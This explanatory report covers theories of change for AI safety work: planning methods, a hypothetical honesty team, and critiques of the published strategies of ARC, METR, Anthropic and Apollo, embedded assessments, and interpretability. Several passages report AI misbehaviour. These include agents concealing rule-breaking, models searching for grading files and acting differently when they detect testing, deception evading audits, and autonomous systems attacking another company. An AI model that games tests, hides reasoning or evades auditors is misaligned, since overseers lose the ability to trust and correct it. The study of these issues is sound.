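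A chain still describes the team's experiments on small open models well, because the team largely controls them. The richer formats are for the parts of the map where other people decide what happens.

### Outcome mapping

Canada's International Development Research Centre, which funds research in poorer countries, published a method called outcome mapping in 2001. The centre's projects could rarely prove that they had caused later improvements in people's lives, but they could observe whether the people they worked with had changed their behaviour.

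Planners begin by naming their "boundary partners", meaning the people or groups the project deals with directly and can hope to influence. For each partner, they describe the behaviour they would ideally like to see. They then write a series of progress markers, which are observable changes in what the partner does, graded from easy to ambitious. The developer's training staff are an obvious boundary partner for the honesty team:

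| Grade | Progress markers for the training staff |
|---|---|
| **Expect to see** | They tell the team which ability tests the method must pass |
| **Like to see** | They commit computing time to a trial and tell the team what went wrong |
| **Love to see** | They use the method on a model due for release, and change later training if it makes the model less honest |

In the team's chain, "a developer adopts the method" is a single arrow that either holds or doesn't. With graded markers, the team can distinguish staff who ran a trial and then stopped from staff who never replied to an email, and respond differently to each.

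Choosing boundary partners also shows whom the team can't reach directly. The honesty team never meets the committee that approves releases, so the committee can't be one of its partners. The committee will see the model's reports only if someone on the training staff brings them, so the team needs a progress marker for that.

The main drawback is record-keeping, since somebody has to note what each partner does throughout the project. The easy markers can also make a project look more successful than it is. A team could spend three years collecting "expect to see" behaviour from ten friendly developers and describe this as steady progress. A team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance when each partner should have reached the middle grade of markers, and what to do if one hasn't.

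### Participatory impact pathways analysis

This method came out of agricultural research, where scientists had to work with farmers, seed companies and government advisers who each knew part of the problem. Boru Douthwaite, an evaluator, had earlier drawn an impact pathway for a project on striga, a parasitic weed that devastates cereal crops in Africa. According to Rogers, nobody yet knew the best way to control the weed, and the answer varied from place to place. The diagram therefore showed researchers and villages going through repeated rounds of building and using knowledge. The plan included monitoring by the participants, because each round was supposed to improve the next.

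Douthwaite and others later developed this into a workshop method, which a large international research programme on water and food used to plan its projects. Participants trace the causes of the problem and describe what success would look like. They then draw one network map of who currently works with, pays or advises whom, and another of the relationships that would exist if the project had succeeded. They compare the two to find which relationships are missing. Finally, they make a table of who must do what differently, what each person would have to learn or believe first, and how the project will help.

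If the honesty team tried this with a few people from a developer, the first network map might show that the staff who teach the model to confess never talk to the staff who set rewards in later training. The team's chain combines both groups as "the developer's training staff". This lack of contact is a likely reason for the model's honesty to weaken, and a monthly meeting might do more to prevent that than another experiment.

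A good workshop takes two or three days and needs people from several organisations in the same room. That is a lot to ask of a developer's staff, who may not be free to tell outsiders how their company works. The team could get part of the benefit by drawing the network map itself and asking one former employee to correct it. But a workshop is also meant to make participants feel that the plan is theirs, and this alternative wouldn't do that.

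### Actor-based theories of change

Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell's *Theories of Change in Reality* (2024) is a collection of essays by evaluators. In one of them, Andrew Koleros argues that a problem persists because of the way many different people behave towards each other, so planners should map those people before they map the project.

Koleros's example is low employment among young women, a problem close to the one in Weiss's job-training programme. The map of the current state shows employers recruiting in ways that exclude young women, training colleges teaching skills that employers don't need, government rules that affect how many jobs there are, and community leaders who disapprove of women working. A map of the future state shows how each of them would behave if the problem were solved. Planners then write a short theory of change for each actor. For the colleges, a grant pays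 for advice and new teaching materials, and the colleges build links with industry and start to teach skills that employers want. This chain has its own assumptions, including that employers are interested in such links.

A chain that began with the training course would probably have left out the community leaders. It could also suggest that better courses are enough, whereas an actor map shows that well-trained women will still be unemployed if employers don't change how they recruit. Actor maps suit funders particularly well, because a funder can give different grants to change the behaviour of different actors.

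The drawback is that somebody has to understand all those actors. A small research team can't also reform government policy, and may find the full map discouraging. According to Koleros's essay, aid programmes have used the approach successfully, but philanthropic foundations have not widely adopted it. His example illustrates what the method can describe, but it doesn't show that programmes planned this way do better.

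### Causal loops and systems maps

A causal loop diagram shows quantities that can rise or fall, with arrows between them. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing, which means it amplifies changes. A loop with an odd number is balancing and tends to counteract them.

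Engineers have used feedback loops since the 1960s to study research and development projects. In one common loop, a project falls behind, staff work longer hours, get tired and make more mistakes, and correcting the mistakes puts the project further behind. A linear chain can't show this because the last event also causes the first.

In participatory systems mapping, people who know different parts of a problem build a larger map of this kind together, often with dozens of quantities, and argue about each arrow. They can then examine one part of the map, such as everything that affects one outcome. British evaluators have used these maps to study energy and environmental policy.

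Building such a map takes days of many people's time. The finished map also shows the direction of each effect but not its size or speed. A loop that takes ten years looks the same on paper as one that takes a week, though the ten-year loop hardly matters to someone with a two-year grant. A group can partly address this by writing a rough delay next to each arrow.

### The honesty team's map, redrawn

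The honesty team's chain ends when the model's reports change a decision. To redraw it as an actor map, the team asks what each person does now, what they would need to do, and why they might refuse:

| Actor | Now | What they would need to do | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Reward the agent for finishing jobs | Use the method, and check the agent's honesty after every later stage | It takes time they could spend on abilities |
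| Release committee | Relies on the agent's own reports that tests passed | Act on the agent's admissions | They seem minor, or there are too many |
| Managers responsible for the launch | Press for release on the planned date | Accept a delay when an admission is serious | Delays cost sales |
| Outside evaluator | Tests for dangerous abilities | Run the private honesty test on every release | Nobody pays for it |
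| Hospital group | Buys on price and speed | Ask for the results of the honesty test | It has never heard of the test |

The map adds the managers responsible for the launch, who had no place in the chain, so the team can see how they might react if the project works. When the agent admits to more skipped tests, the committee delays the agent's release for longer. Longer delays lead the managers to put more pressure on the training staff to reduce the number of admissions, and more pressure leads to fewer admissions. Only the last arrow has a minus sign, so this is a balancing loop. A method that works as intended will therefore create pressure that could undo its effect.

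The pressure isn't necessarily bad, since the staff can respond by training the agent to break fewer rules. They can also respond, perhaps without meaning to, by training it to admit less. Suppose the agent does 2,000 practice jobs before each release, and a separate log records every skipped step:

| | First release | Next release, if staff reduce the rule-breaking | Next release, if staff train away the admissions |
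|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs in which the agent broke a rule** | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| **Jobs in which it admitted this** | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| **Share admitted** | 90% | 90% | 45% |

A committee that is shown only the admissions sees the same apparent improvement in both cases, a fall from 90 to 45. It would need the log to find out that in the last column the agent is as careless as before and much less honest.

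Because of the loop, the team now needs an outside evaluator even if a developer adopts the method enthusiastically, since somebody without a launch date should run the private test on each release. Under the old plan, the team would look for one only if no developer had committed computing time by June 2027. The team should also work on shortening the delay an admission causes. If an engineer can rerun a skipped test in ten minutes, the managers have less reason to object. Before the first trial, the team can ask the developer to judge its training staff by the rule-breaking in the log and never by the number of admissions.

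The feedback loop also changes the best time to judge the project. At the first release, the loop has not yet completed a cycle, so a funder who checks then will see an honest model and a committee that listens. The second release is a much better test. The team also needs to revise the probability of 0.6 it gave to its fourth link, which is that staff apply the method properly and the honesty lasts. A single fixed number is wrong if the honesty is less likely to last after the reports have delayed a launch.

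### Preparing for surprises

Some outcomes won't be on any map. In another essay in *Theories of Change in Reality*, Rogers recommends treating a theory of change as a rough guide that people keep revising. One way to organise this is "strategy testing", which the Asia Foundation has used. About every four months, staff discuss what has happened since the last review, use it to question each part of the strategy, and agree on changes. With a review every four months, the honesty team would probably notice a change in how developers train their models before wasting a year's work.

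A team can also look for surprises in advance. In the same book, Rick Davies, Lara Mani and Tom Hobson describe ParEvo, a method in which 10 to 15 people write stories about the future in rounds, each time choosing a story and adding the next event. Stories that nobody continues end there, and the rest branch. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge used ParEvo to explore how governments might manage the risks of biotechnology research. After eight rounds, 11 stories were still going and 20 had ended. Participants considered most of the stories realistic, but relatively few both likely and desirable.

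The surviving stories mentioned more than 70 real institutions and 29 countries, far more than most planners would put in a diagram. That is a good reason to use ParEvo before drawing a map, since it may bring up actors everyone had forgotten, but it doesn't show that the stories are accurate. Participants also tended to continue their own contributions rather than other people's, which reduces the benefit of working as a group. By early 2022, Davies and colleagues were designing another exercise, in which researchers funded by an American foundation would imagine how people might take up their work and then repeat the exercise every six months.

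### Keeping a larger map readable and testable

Critics object that maps like these soon become impossible to read. Five actors can have 20 arrows from one to another, and ten can have 90. Rogers describes how Marian Barnes and colleagues tried to use theories of change to evaluate Health Action Zones, a British programme to reduce health inequalities. The programme involved many partners with different aims, and their theories differed between projects and even within them. The evaluators concluded that this had stretched the approach until it became "both methodologically and theoretically fragile".

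Another objection is that nothing could prove such a map wrong. In the honesty team's loop, admissions can fall either because the agent behaves better or because it has stopped confessing. If admissions rise instead, the team can say that the pressure hasn't started yet. A map that fits every result can't be used to predict any of them. The Friday logframe was better in this respect, because "two developers adopt the method by 2028" can turn out to be false.

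The usual response is to nest simple chains inside the larger map. Rogers's later essay suggests separate diagrams for the overview and for the details of particular links. In *Theories of Change in Reality*, Penny Hawkins and Zazie Tolmer describe nesting chains for young companies that wanted to do good as well as make money. One chain explained how a company's product would help people, another why customers would buy it, and a third how sales would grow. Similar chains for an alignment method could cover whether it makes a model safer, why one developer would use it, and how it would spread to others.

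The honesty team can therefore keep its five links unchanged. Within the actor map, they describe what the team and the training staff do before the first release, and each link can still fail. The team would show a new funder the chain and the loop, and keep the table of actors for its own meetings.

Nesting makes the map easier to read, but to test the loop, the team has to write a prediction about it. It might predict that if the committee delays the first release because of the agent's admissions, and the developer still judges its staff by the number of admissions, the share admitted on the private test will fall by at least a fifth by the next release. A fall would not prove that pressure from managers was the cause, so the team would have to weigh other explanations, which is the purpose of contribution analysis. But if the share holds steady through two delayed releases, the loop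 is either wrong or too weak to matter, and the team should take it off the map.

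## Reading the theories of change that alignment organisations publish

The honesty team can test its map because it knows which links it is unsure about. A funder, job applicant or journalist looking at someone else's organisation usually has only what it has published, which may be a page of text or a single sentence. Such a reader can get a long way by trying to answer five questions from the text:

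1. Who has to decide something differently before the work makes anyone safer?
2. How would the work reach that decision?
3. What has to be true for this to happen, and how could the work do harm?
4. What would make the organisation stop or change course?
5. When did someone write the text, and has anyone revised it since?

If the text doesn't answer one of these questions, readers can ask the organisation. Its staff may have thought about the question already, since a short web page has to leave things out and many teams keep their working maps private.

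The first question is usually the most revealing. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* advises people who build safety tests that if they don't know what actions a test should lead to, working that out is often more valuable than building the test, and often nobody else will do it.

Readers also need to know who wrote the text, because an official page, an employee's personal comment and an outsider's summary can describe the same work quite differently.

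### ARC, METR and Anthropic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that does mostly theoretical research. In 2021 its founder, Paul Christiano, hoped to find training algorithms that worked well enough in practice for AI companies to adopt them immediately. He planned to publish the ideas, talk to people at the companies, consult for them, and advise anyone pressing the companies to take alignment seriously. If the companies still weren't interested, people working on alignment would at least have a shared proposal to campaign for. The plan answers the first two questions well and includes a fallback, but it leaves out what would make ARC give up.

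A later, undated description of ARC's research has the opposite strengths. The researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can think of a plausible story in which it eventually fails, so they can rule out most ideas on paper. They acknowledge that they may therefore miss methods that depend on the structure of real models. They expect to continue with similar theoretical problems until they "become more pessimistic about tractability" or ARC is big enough to branch out. That is a condition for changing course, although an outsider couldn't tell when ARC had met it. But the description now identifies the people who would use the results only as "practitioners", and it includes almost nothing on how the work would reach them. Someone who read only one of these two texts would get a poor idea of ARC's plan.

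METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets out three aims: to produce the first industry-wide assessments of the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI, to find better ways to predict dangerous abilities, and to develop methods for measuring how well automated monitoring works. All three are outputs. The reasons for wanting them are easier to find in an unofficial, personal comment from 2026. According to that comment, an AI catastrophe should not take the world by surprise, and an independent group of experts can act as a counterweight to AI companies. If politicians become more willing to act, METR can help them act sensibly. Its reviewers may also find faults in a company's safeguards that its own staff have missed, and they make it more likely that the public hears about serious incidents.

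These routes are believable, but the comment gives no criteria for abandoning any of them. The commenter thought METR's broad theory had hardly changed over the years, but also admitted to having a poor memory and might once have put more weight on getting companies to make conditional commitments. A series of dated official statements would have shown whether the theory had changed.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) collects descriptions of problems that individual members of one of the company's safety teams thought important. It isn't a plan, though it looks like one, and the team called it a "tasting menu". The intended users are clearly AI developers, because the team was looking for research they would find useful for making future systems safe. For some topics, the team also described the main difficulty. For instance, probes trained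 on artificial examples may not detect bad behaviour that a model produces itself.

The Anthropic team made clear that it wasn't necessarily working on these topics or supporting anyone who was. One of them, how to tell when a model is being honest about things its overseers can't check, is the honesty team's problem. The honesty team can cite the topic's inclusion as evidence that somebody at a frontier developer cares about the problem, but it shouldn't take this as a sign that Anthropic will try its method, which would require computing time and somebody's approval.

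| Text | Who decides | How the work reaches them | Assumptions and harms | Reason to stop | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's plan, from its founder | AI companies | Publishing, talks, consulting, outside pressure | A fallback if companies refuse | None | 2021 |
| ARC's own research page | "Practitioners" | Hardly anything | The method may miss good ideas | Pessimism about progress | None |
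| Personal comment on METR | Companies, politicians | Three short stories | Politicians may become readier to act | None | 2026 |
| Anthropic team's list | AI developers | Left to the researcher | Difficulties with some methods | None | 2025 |

### Sixty-seven one-line theories

The largest collection of such statements is the 2025 "Shallow review of technical AI safety" by the consultancy Arb Research. It covers about 70 lines of research and links to some 800 papers and posts. Most entries have a short "theory of change". The 67 theories include a general one for the everyday work of training models to behave well.

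Only two of the 67 entries clearly identify an organisation outside the research team that would use the results. In one, tests of what models can do would inform frontier labs and regulators; in the other, a group that builds open tools for explaining AI hopes to "get invited to improve lab processes". A third entry mentions labs, but only as the companies likely to build AGI.

Failure conditions are just as rare. The one clear case is the entry on monitoring a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem), which works only if that text accurately reflects the model's reasoning and training doesn't teach the model to obscure it. Two other entries come close. One includes tracking whether weaker models stop being able to supervise stronger ones. The other states that debate between AI systems and related methods are probably not sufficient for safety. The entries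 therefore contain two adopters and one failure condition on a strict count, or three of each on a generous one.

Many of the entries use "we" instead of naming who decides. For example, the entry on filtering training data includes the claim that "we can prevent the model from learning dangerous capabilities", but only the company that trains the model can do that. A fuller version, which somebody could check with a developer, would be that a frontier developer removes documents about making pathogens from its training data, even though this costs money and may make the model worse at biology.

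Alignment researchers may think about adoption and failure more than these entries show. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and described its reviewers as non-specialists in almost all of the work, though it did ask 50 researchers for a quick check. Some entries also have a separate list of criticisms, and many have a label for how hard alignment would have to be for the work to help, which is an assumption recorded in a different place. The general entry has the opposite problem, since it uses the word "assume" eight times but has almost no steps.

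The review's summaries can be less complete or more testable than the organisations' own accounts. In the entry on measuring how long a task AI can complete, METR's best-known work, the theory ends when somebody identifies a dangerous ability. The personal comment on METR extends the theory to companies and politicians. But the entry on formal explanations of neural networks, ARC's subject, gives a more testable goal than ARC's own page does. That goal is a method that predicts a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network many times and counting. The review is a good way to find groups working on a problem, but a funder should read what a group has written itself before judging its theory.

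### Apollo Research's plan for auditing

Apollo Research published a much fuller account when it was less than six months old. In Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an auditor is anyone who checks whether AI systems, and the way companies develop them, are safe. Apollo wanted to do this from outside the companies, and described five kinds of audit:

| Kind of audit | What auditors examine | How it would help |
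|---|---|---|
| AI system | What a model can do and tends to do | Developers find a dangerous model before they release it |
| Training design | Training data, computing power and plans for the training run | Developers are less likely to create a dangerous model at all |
| Deployment | Who may use a model, and with which tools | Developers hold back or limit risky releases |
| Security | Protection against theft, misuse and escape | Fewer people, and fewer AI systems, gain access they shouldn't have |
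| Governance | How companies, regulators and auditors make decisions | Somebody notices bad arrangements and can fix them |

The argument for testing AI systems is that a developer without good tests might unknowingly release a misaligned model, so its first attempt at alignment has to succeed. Good tests mean it can catch the problem, change its methods and try again. Alignment would then become more like ordinary engineering, in which people learn from failures that do little damage.

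Apollo also listed eight limits of auditing, several of which are ways it could do harm. Audits could give false confidence, either by accident or because a company uses them to look safer than it is. Companies might do less safety work of their own and use auditors to protect themselves from legal liability. Behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model lacks one. Developers may train their models to pass the tests. Even if they don't, the models that pass every test may include the ones that are best at deceiving people. Auditors often can't tell a developer how to fix what they find, and they have no power to stop a release. They also have a reason to please the companies they audit, because there are only a few to work for.

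Barnett and Thiergart later wanted regulators to demand roughly this list of assumptions from developers, but Apollo wrote its list voluntarily and about its own work. The list answers the first three questions on the checklist well. On the fourth, Apollo accepted that if its eight assumptions were wrong, auditing might be a poor use of talented people's time, or its strategy would have to change significantly, so the strategy depends on all eight. But Apollo gave no dates or thresholds, so a reader in late 2026 has to decide what would count as failure.

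### How outside assessors got inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Early in 2026, some developers gave METR their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the developers decided which non-public information METR could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

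Then OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), details of the attack alarmed the field. In September, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". The *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* had predicted that warning shots and model releases would drive action more than tests do, and this sequence fits that prediction. Apollo's 2023 plan had relied on audits to produce the evidence that moves people to act. Here an accident seems to have produced much of that evidence, and the audits came afterwards.

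The two companies kept their promises in different ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These are the main terms for three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
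|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | People OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| **Access** | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| **Company's control over the report** | Can require some redactions, but has no veto | Can request redaction of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

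The terms for METR come from Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR got better access, but the public didn't see much more. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this material was confidential and could have helped its competitors move faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, though METR could at least tell them so. NPR reported that even with the redactions, the assessment led to calls for new regulation, which is one of the routes in the personal comment on METR.

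OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees help outsiders notice problems they wouldn't think to ask about, so limiting contact with employees could keep those problems hidden. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's, but Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

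Goodfire, by contrast, will use interpretability to help OpenAI monitor and debug a training run, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but by a different pathway, in which only OpenAI's staff have to act. Calling all four organisations "assessors" hides that difference.

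### Apollo's eight assumptions in late 2026

Apollo's first assumption was that regulations would require external, independent audits. The new arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. Both companies have linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI into its arrangement. Apollo had warned that if companies choose their own auditors, competition will lower both the cost of audits and the standard of safety. OpenAI chose its four assessors, screens Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. There is no evidence yet that it picked lenient assessors, and Mowshowitz considered all four good choices. But a company can withdraw a promise much more easily than it can ignore a law, and Mowshowitz already suspects that OpenAI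 is retreating from Altman's September pledge.

The second assumption, that regulations would require action on worrying findings, has less support. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can complain to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. The findings will therefore reach people who oversee the company, but the published terms don't oblige anyone to act on them. Apollo Research itself wrote in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in real decisions. A good signpost would be a developer that delays or changes a training run and publicly cites an assessor's finding as the reason.

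According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one of OpenAI's principles is to give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This could lead to more fixes, since a company has a deadline and a reason to meet it. It could also mean that the public learns of a problem only when it no longer embarrasses the company.

Apollo's third assumption was that people can align advanced AI by studying current systems, finding their faults and improving the methods. The assumption would fail if alignment turned out to be impossible, or if abilities jumped so suddenly that a new model could fool every test at once. Neither has clearly happened. But according to Apollo Research, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. A gradual decline wouldn't meet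 either of Apollo's conditions for failure, but within a year or two it could also leave auditors with models that fool every test.

Cost was the fourth. Six people for four months is two person-years, a trivial expense for a frontier developer. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. These pilots show only that a narrow audit is affordable. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on them, and the alignment of models. A team of six would then work six person-years annually at each developer, and the team would probably need to be larger. Even that looks cheap for the companies, but finding enough qualified people who don't already work for a developer may be harder.

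The fifth assumption has failed most plainly. Auditing a model only after training assumes that it is safe to build the model without auditors. Apollo was mainly thinking of a model that copies itself out of the company during training. The Hugging Face attack was a different kind of event, but it also showed that building a model without auditors can be unsafe. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally for months before anyone outside sees them.

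A few companies still control access to the most capable models, as the sixth assumption requires, so auditors can reach those models through a handful of agreements. The assumption holds less well for models just behind the frontier. Arb Research found in 2025 that Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights, often as soon as training ends. Anyone with the weights can remove safety training fairly easily with a little more training, so an audit of the original version doesn't cover what people run. If the open models catch up, or if today's frontier abilities are already dangerous, auditing a few companies will miss much of the risk.

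Apollo's seventh assumption was that interpretability would progress, which it hoped would allow stronger guarantees than behavioural tests. Apollo Research (2024) reported that its interpretability team published three papers in the organisation's first year. Whether the field can provide such guarantees is disputed, and in the OpenAI pilot Goodfire is responsible for the interpretability work. Apollo's recent plans rely more on being able to read a model's chain of thought. That evidence is available now, but its value depends on how closely what a model writes matches how it reaches its decisions.

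The last assumption was that developers wouldn't train their models against the audits. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has trained a model directly on Apollo's tests, but ordinary training may be having a similar effect. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put awareness of being tested at 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with rewards. Some of those models looked for the files containing the grading program. The models did more covert harm when researchers removed the awareness and less when they added it, so a good score can partly reflect a model's belief that it is being tested.

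OpenAI found that by the end of training to improve their abilities, some models reasoned about tests and rewards in such elaborate ways that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model could also guess wrongly, for example by recognising an alignment test but expecting a reward for obeying a dangerous instruction. Its bad answer would then be hard to interpret too.

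In 2023 Apollo suggested keeping some tests secret and using them rarely, but a capable model may recognise these too, just as it may recognise the honesty team's private test. Testing finished models, which was central to Apollo's original work, has therefore become less informative, even if nobody has cheated.

### What Apollo changed, and what it still hasn't said

Apollo Research has responded by focusing on earlier stages of development. It now argues for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. This is close to the second of Apollo's five original kinds of audit. An assessor who can see the rewards doesn't have to infer a model's learned goals from its answers when it may have detected that it is being tested.

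On 1 October 2026, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about its models:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
- People would notice if the model was reasoning about doing so.

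Each of these claims can turn out to be false, so the list is a better basis for an audit than a general question about whether a model is safe. In its November announcement, about six weeks after Apollo's post, OpenAI adopted nearly the same four claims as the subject of Apollo's pilot. That is unusually quick for an outside organisation's idea to reach a frontier developer, but the two may already have been negotiating when Apollo wrote the post, so it's hard to say how much the post itself achieved.

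The agreement covers less than the claims do. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo considers this scope too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and researchers at Nightingale think the assessment may be unable to produce a definite answer. The third claim is especially hard to check from a sample, because a single attempt anywhere in the company would make it false.

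The case for taking part on those terms is that Apollo learns how a frontier developer works and can ask for more next time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes what Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly what it couldn't examine and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rights directly address the danger of false confidence that Apollo identified in 2023, but only if people read past the headline.

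The case against is the eighth of Apollo's original limits. An auditor with very few possible clients has a reason to accept poor terms and call them a first step. Apollo Research's conflict-of-interest rules exclude staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but they don't address the organisation's own need to be invited back. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a stated social purpose. The change may help it grow, and profits from auditing were part of its 2023 plan to pay for research, but it matters more now who pays Apollo.

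Apollo's updates are dated and explain why it changed its methods, so it does much better on the fifth question than most organisations. On the fourth, it still hasn't published a condition for withdrawing. It could set one before the pilot ends, for example that it will refuse a second assessment unless OpenAI lets it examine a whole training run and speak to employees without prior approval. OpenAI would then know that refusing those terms would rule out a second assessment, and readers could tell whether the pilot had been a first step.

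## Interpretability: routes to impact proposed, attacked and revised

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between its input text and its output text. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the field's most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to work out a model's whole computation, potentially in as much detail as a computer program.

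Apollo's plan for auditing assumed that interpretability research would progress. The field is also a useful case for judging what published theories of change achieve. One researcher listed ways interpretability might reduce risk, and another attacked nearly all of them. The first researcher's team later ran experiments and changed direction.

### Nanda's list

Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected about twenty arguments for why interpretability would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Neel Nanda was at Anthropic at the time and now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He wrote the list in one to three hours and called it preliminary. Sorted by who would have to act on the results, the main routes are these:

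| Who would act | What interpretability would let them do |
|---|---|
| Auditors, regulators and rival developers | Check a finished model for misalignment, or only for deception; check a model partway through training; write rules that an auditor can enforce; trust each other's systems |
| Developers | Reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons; put an interpretability tool into the training process; correct a model before it learns to hide its goals; extract a model's knowledge without putting the model to work |
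| Alignment researchers | Find out why a model gives a bad answer; predict what future models will do; look for real examples of dangers that are still theoretical; train AI systems to interpret other AI systems |
| The public and the wider AI field | See evidence that persuades sceptics or supports a slowdown; come to expect that people understand a system before they use it |

One further entry asked whether anybody needs a theory of impact for understanding a black box at all.

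A small discussion group scored the routes out of ten. It put help for alignment researchers first, followed by the two kinds of check on a finished model. Regulation and cooperation between rival developers came last. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously. The group disagreed about when the tools would work. Nanda thought a finished model would be fairly easy to audit, because a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so nothing pushes it to disguise them. He doubted that developers could use the same tools during training, because that would push the model to evade them. Others in the group held the opposite view on both points.

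Someone could have tested that disagreement, but the list included no experiments, no dates and no result that would rule a route out. Many entries, like the one-line theories in Arb Research's review, used "we" for whoever would act. "We can check for misalignment, and only deploy if we're confident it's safe" doesn't identify who would have to hold back a release. These gaps are forgivable in a quick list, and other people found it useful. In 2023, for example, it inspired *Impact stories for model internals*, a workshop exercise to help researchers work out what they were aiming for.

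### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through nearly the whole list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie had taught interpretability at AI safety bootcamps and grew worried about how many newcomers chose it. At the end of one advanced training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. Segerie's main objection was that for almost every task on the list, some simpler method would probably work better.

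Auditors already checked models by talking to them, but they would need far better tools to detect deception from a model's internals. Segerie cited researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help against a deceptive model, and put the field at level two. A deceptive model might also have no deceptive thoughts to find, if it behaves well while someone is watching and misbehaves when it later gets the chance. Cataloguing every concept in the model wouldn't show whether it was deceptive either, since a part that responds to guns may only be recognising guns.

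Segerie repeated Nanda's own objection to developers using an interpretability tool in training, that training would favour models the tool can't read. Segerie also doubted that anyone would learn much from studying a model they never deployed, because companies have strong reasons to build agents and researchers who looked inside the chess program AlphaZero had searched only for concepts already known.

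Alignment researchers hoped to predict future systems, but Segerie argued that they usually noticed a surprising behaviour first and explained it afterwards. For example, ordinary tests had revealed that models suddenly learn to copy sequences during training. Helping other alignment research was a valid route to impact only if some of the other routes worked.

Segerie was least critical of using interpretability for public outreach, because strange failures inside a model make memorable examples. Segerie still thought that a public statement on AI risk had probably done more for coordination than interpretability ever would, and that fascination with interpretability might draw people into building more capable models.

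Segerie also listed harms, which Nanda had not. Partial understanding could give people a false sense of control, companies could use the research to look responsible, and knowledge of a model's internals could help make models more capable. Segerie's example of the last harm was the discovery of "induction heads", the parts of a model that copy patterns from earlier in the text. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field from Stanford, gives this point some support. It cites the same discovery as a success because it led to better model designs.

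Richard Ngo, one of several researchers who replied in the comments, thought Segerie was reasoning about science in the wrong way. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best hope of a principled understanding of how these models work. This defence is hard to test, since a lack of uses so far doesn't count against it. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers had chosen to work on interpretability.

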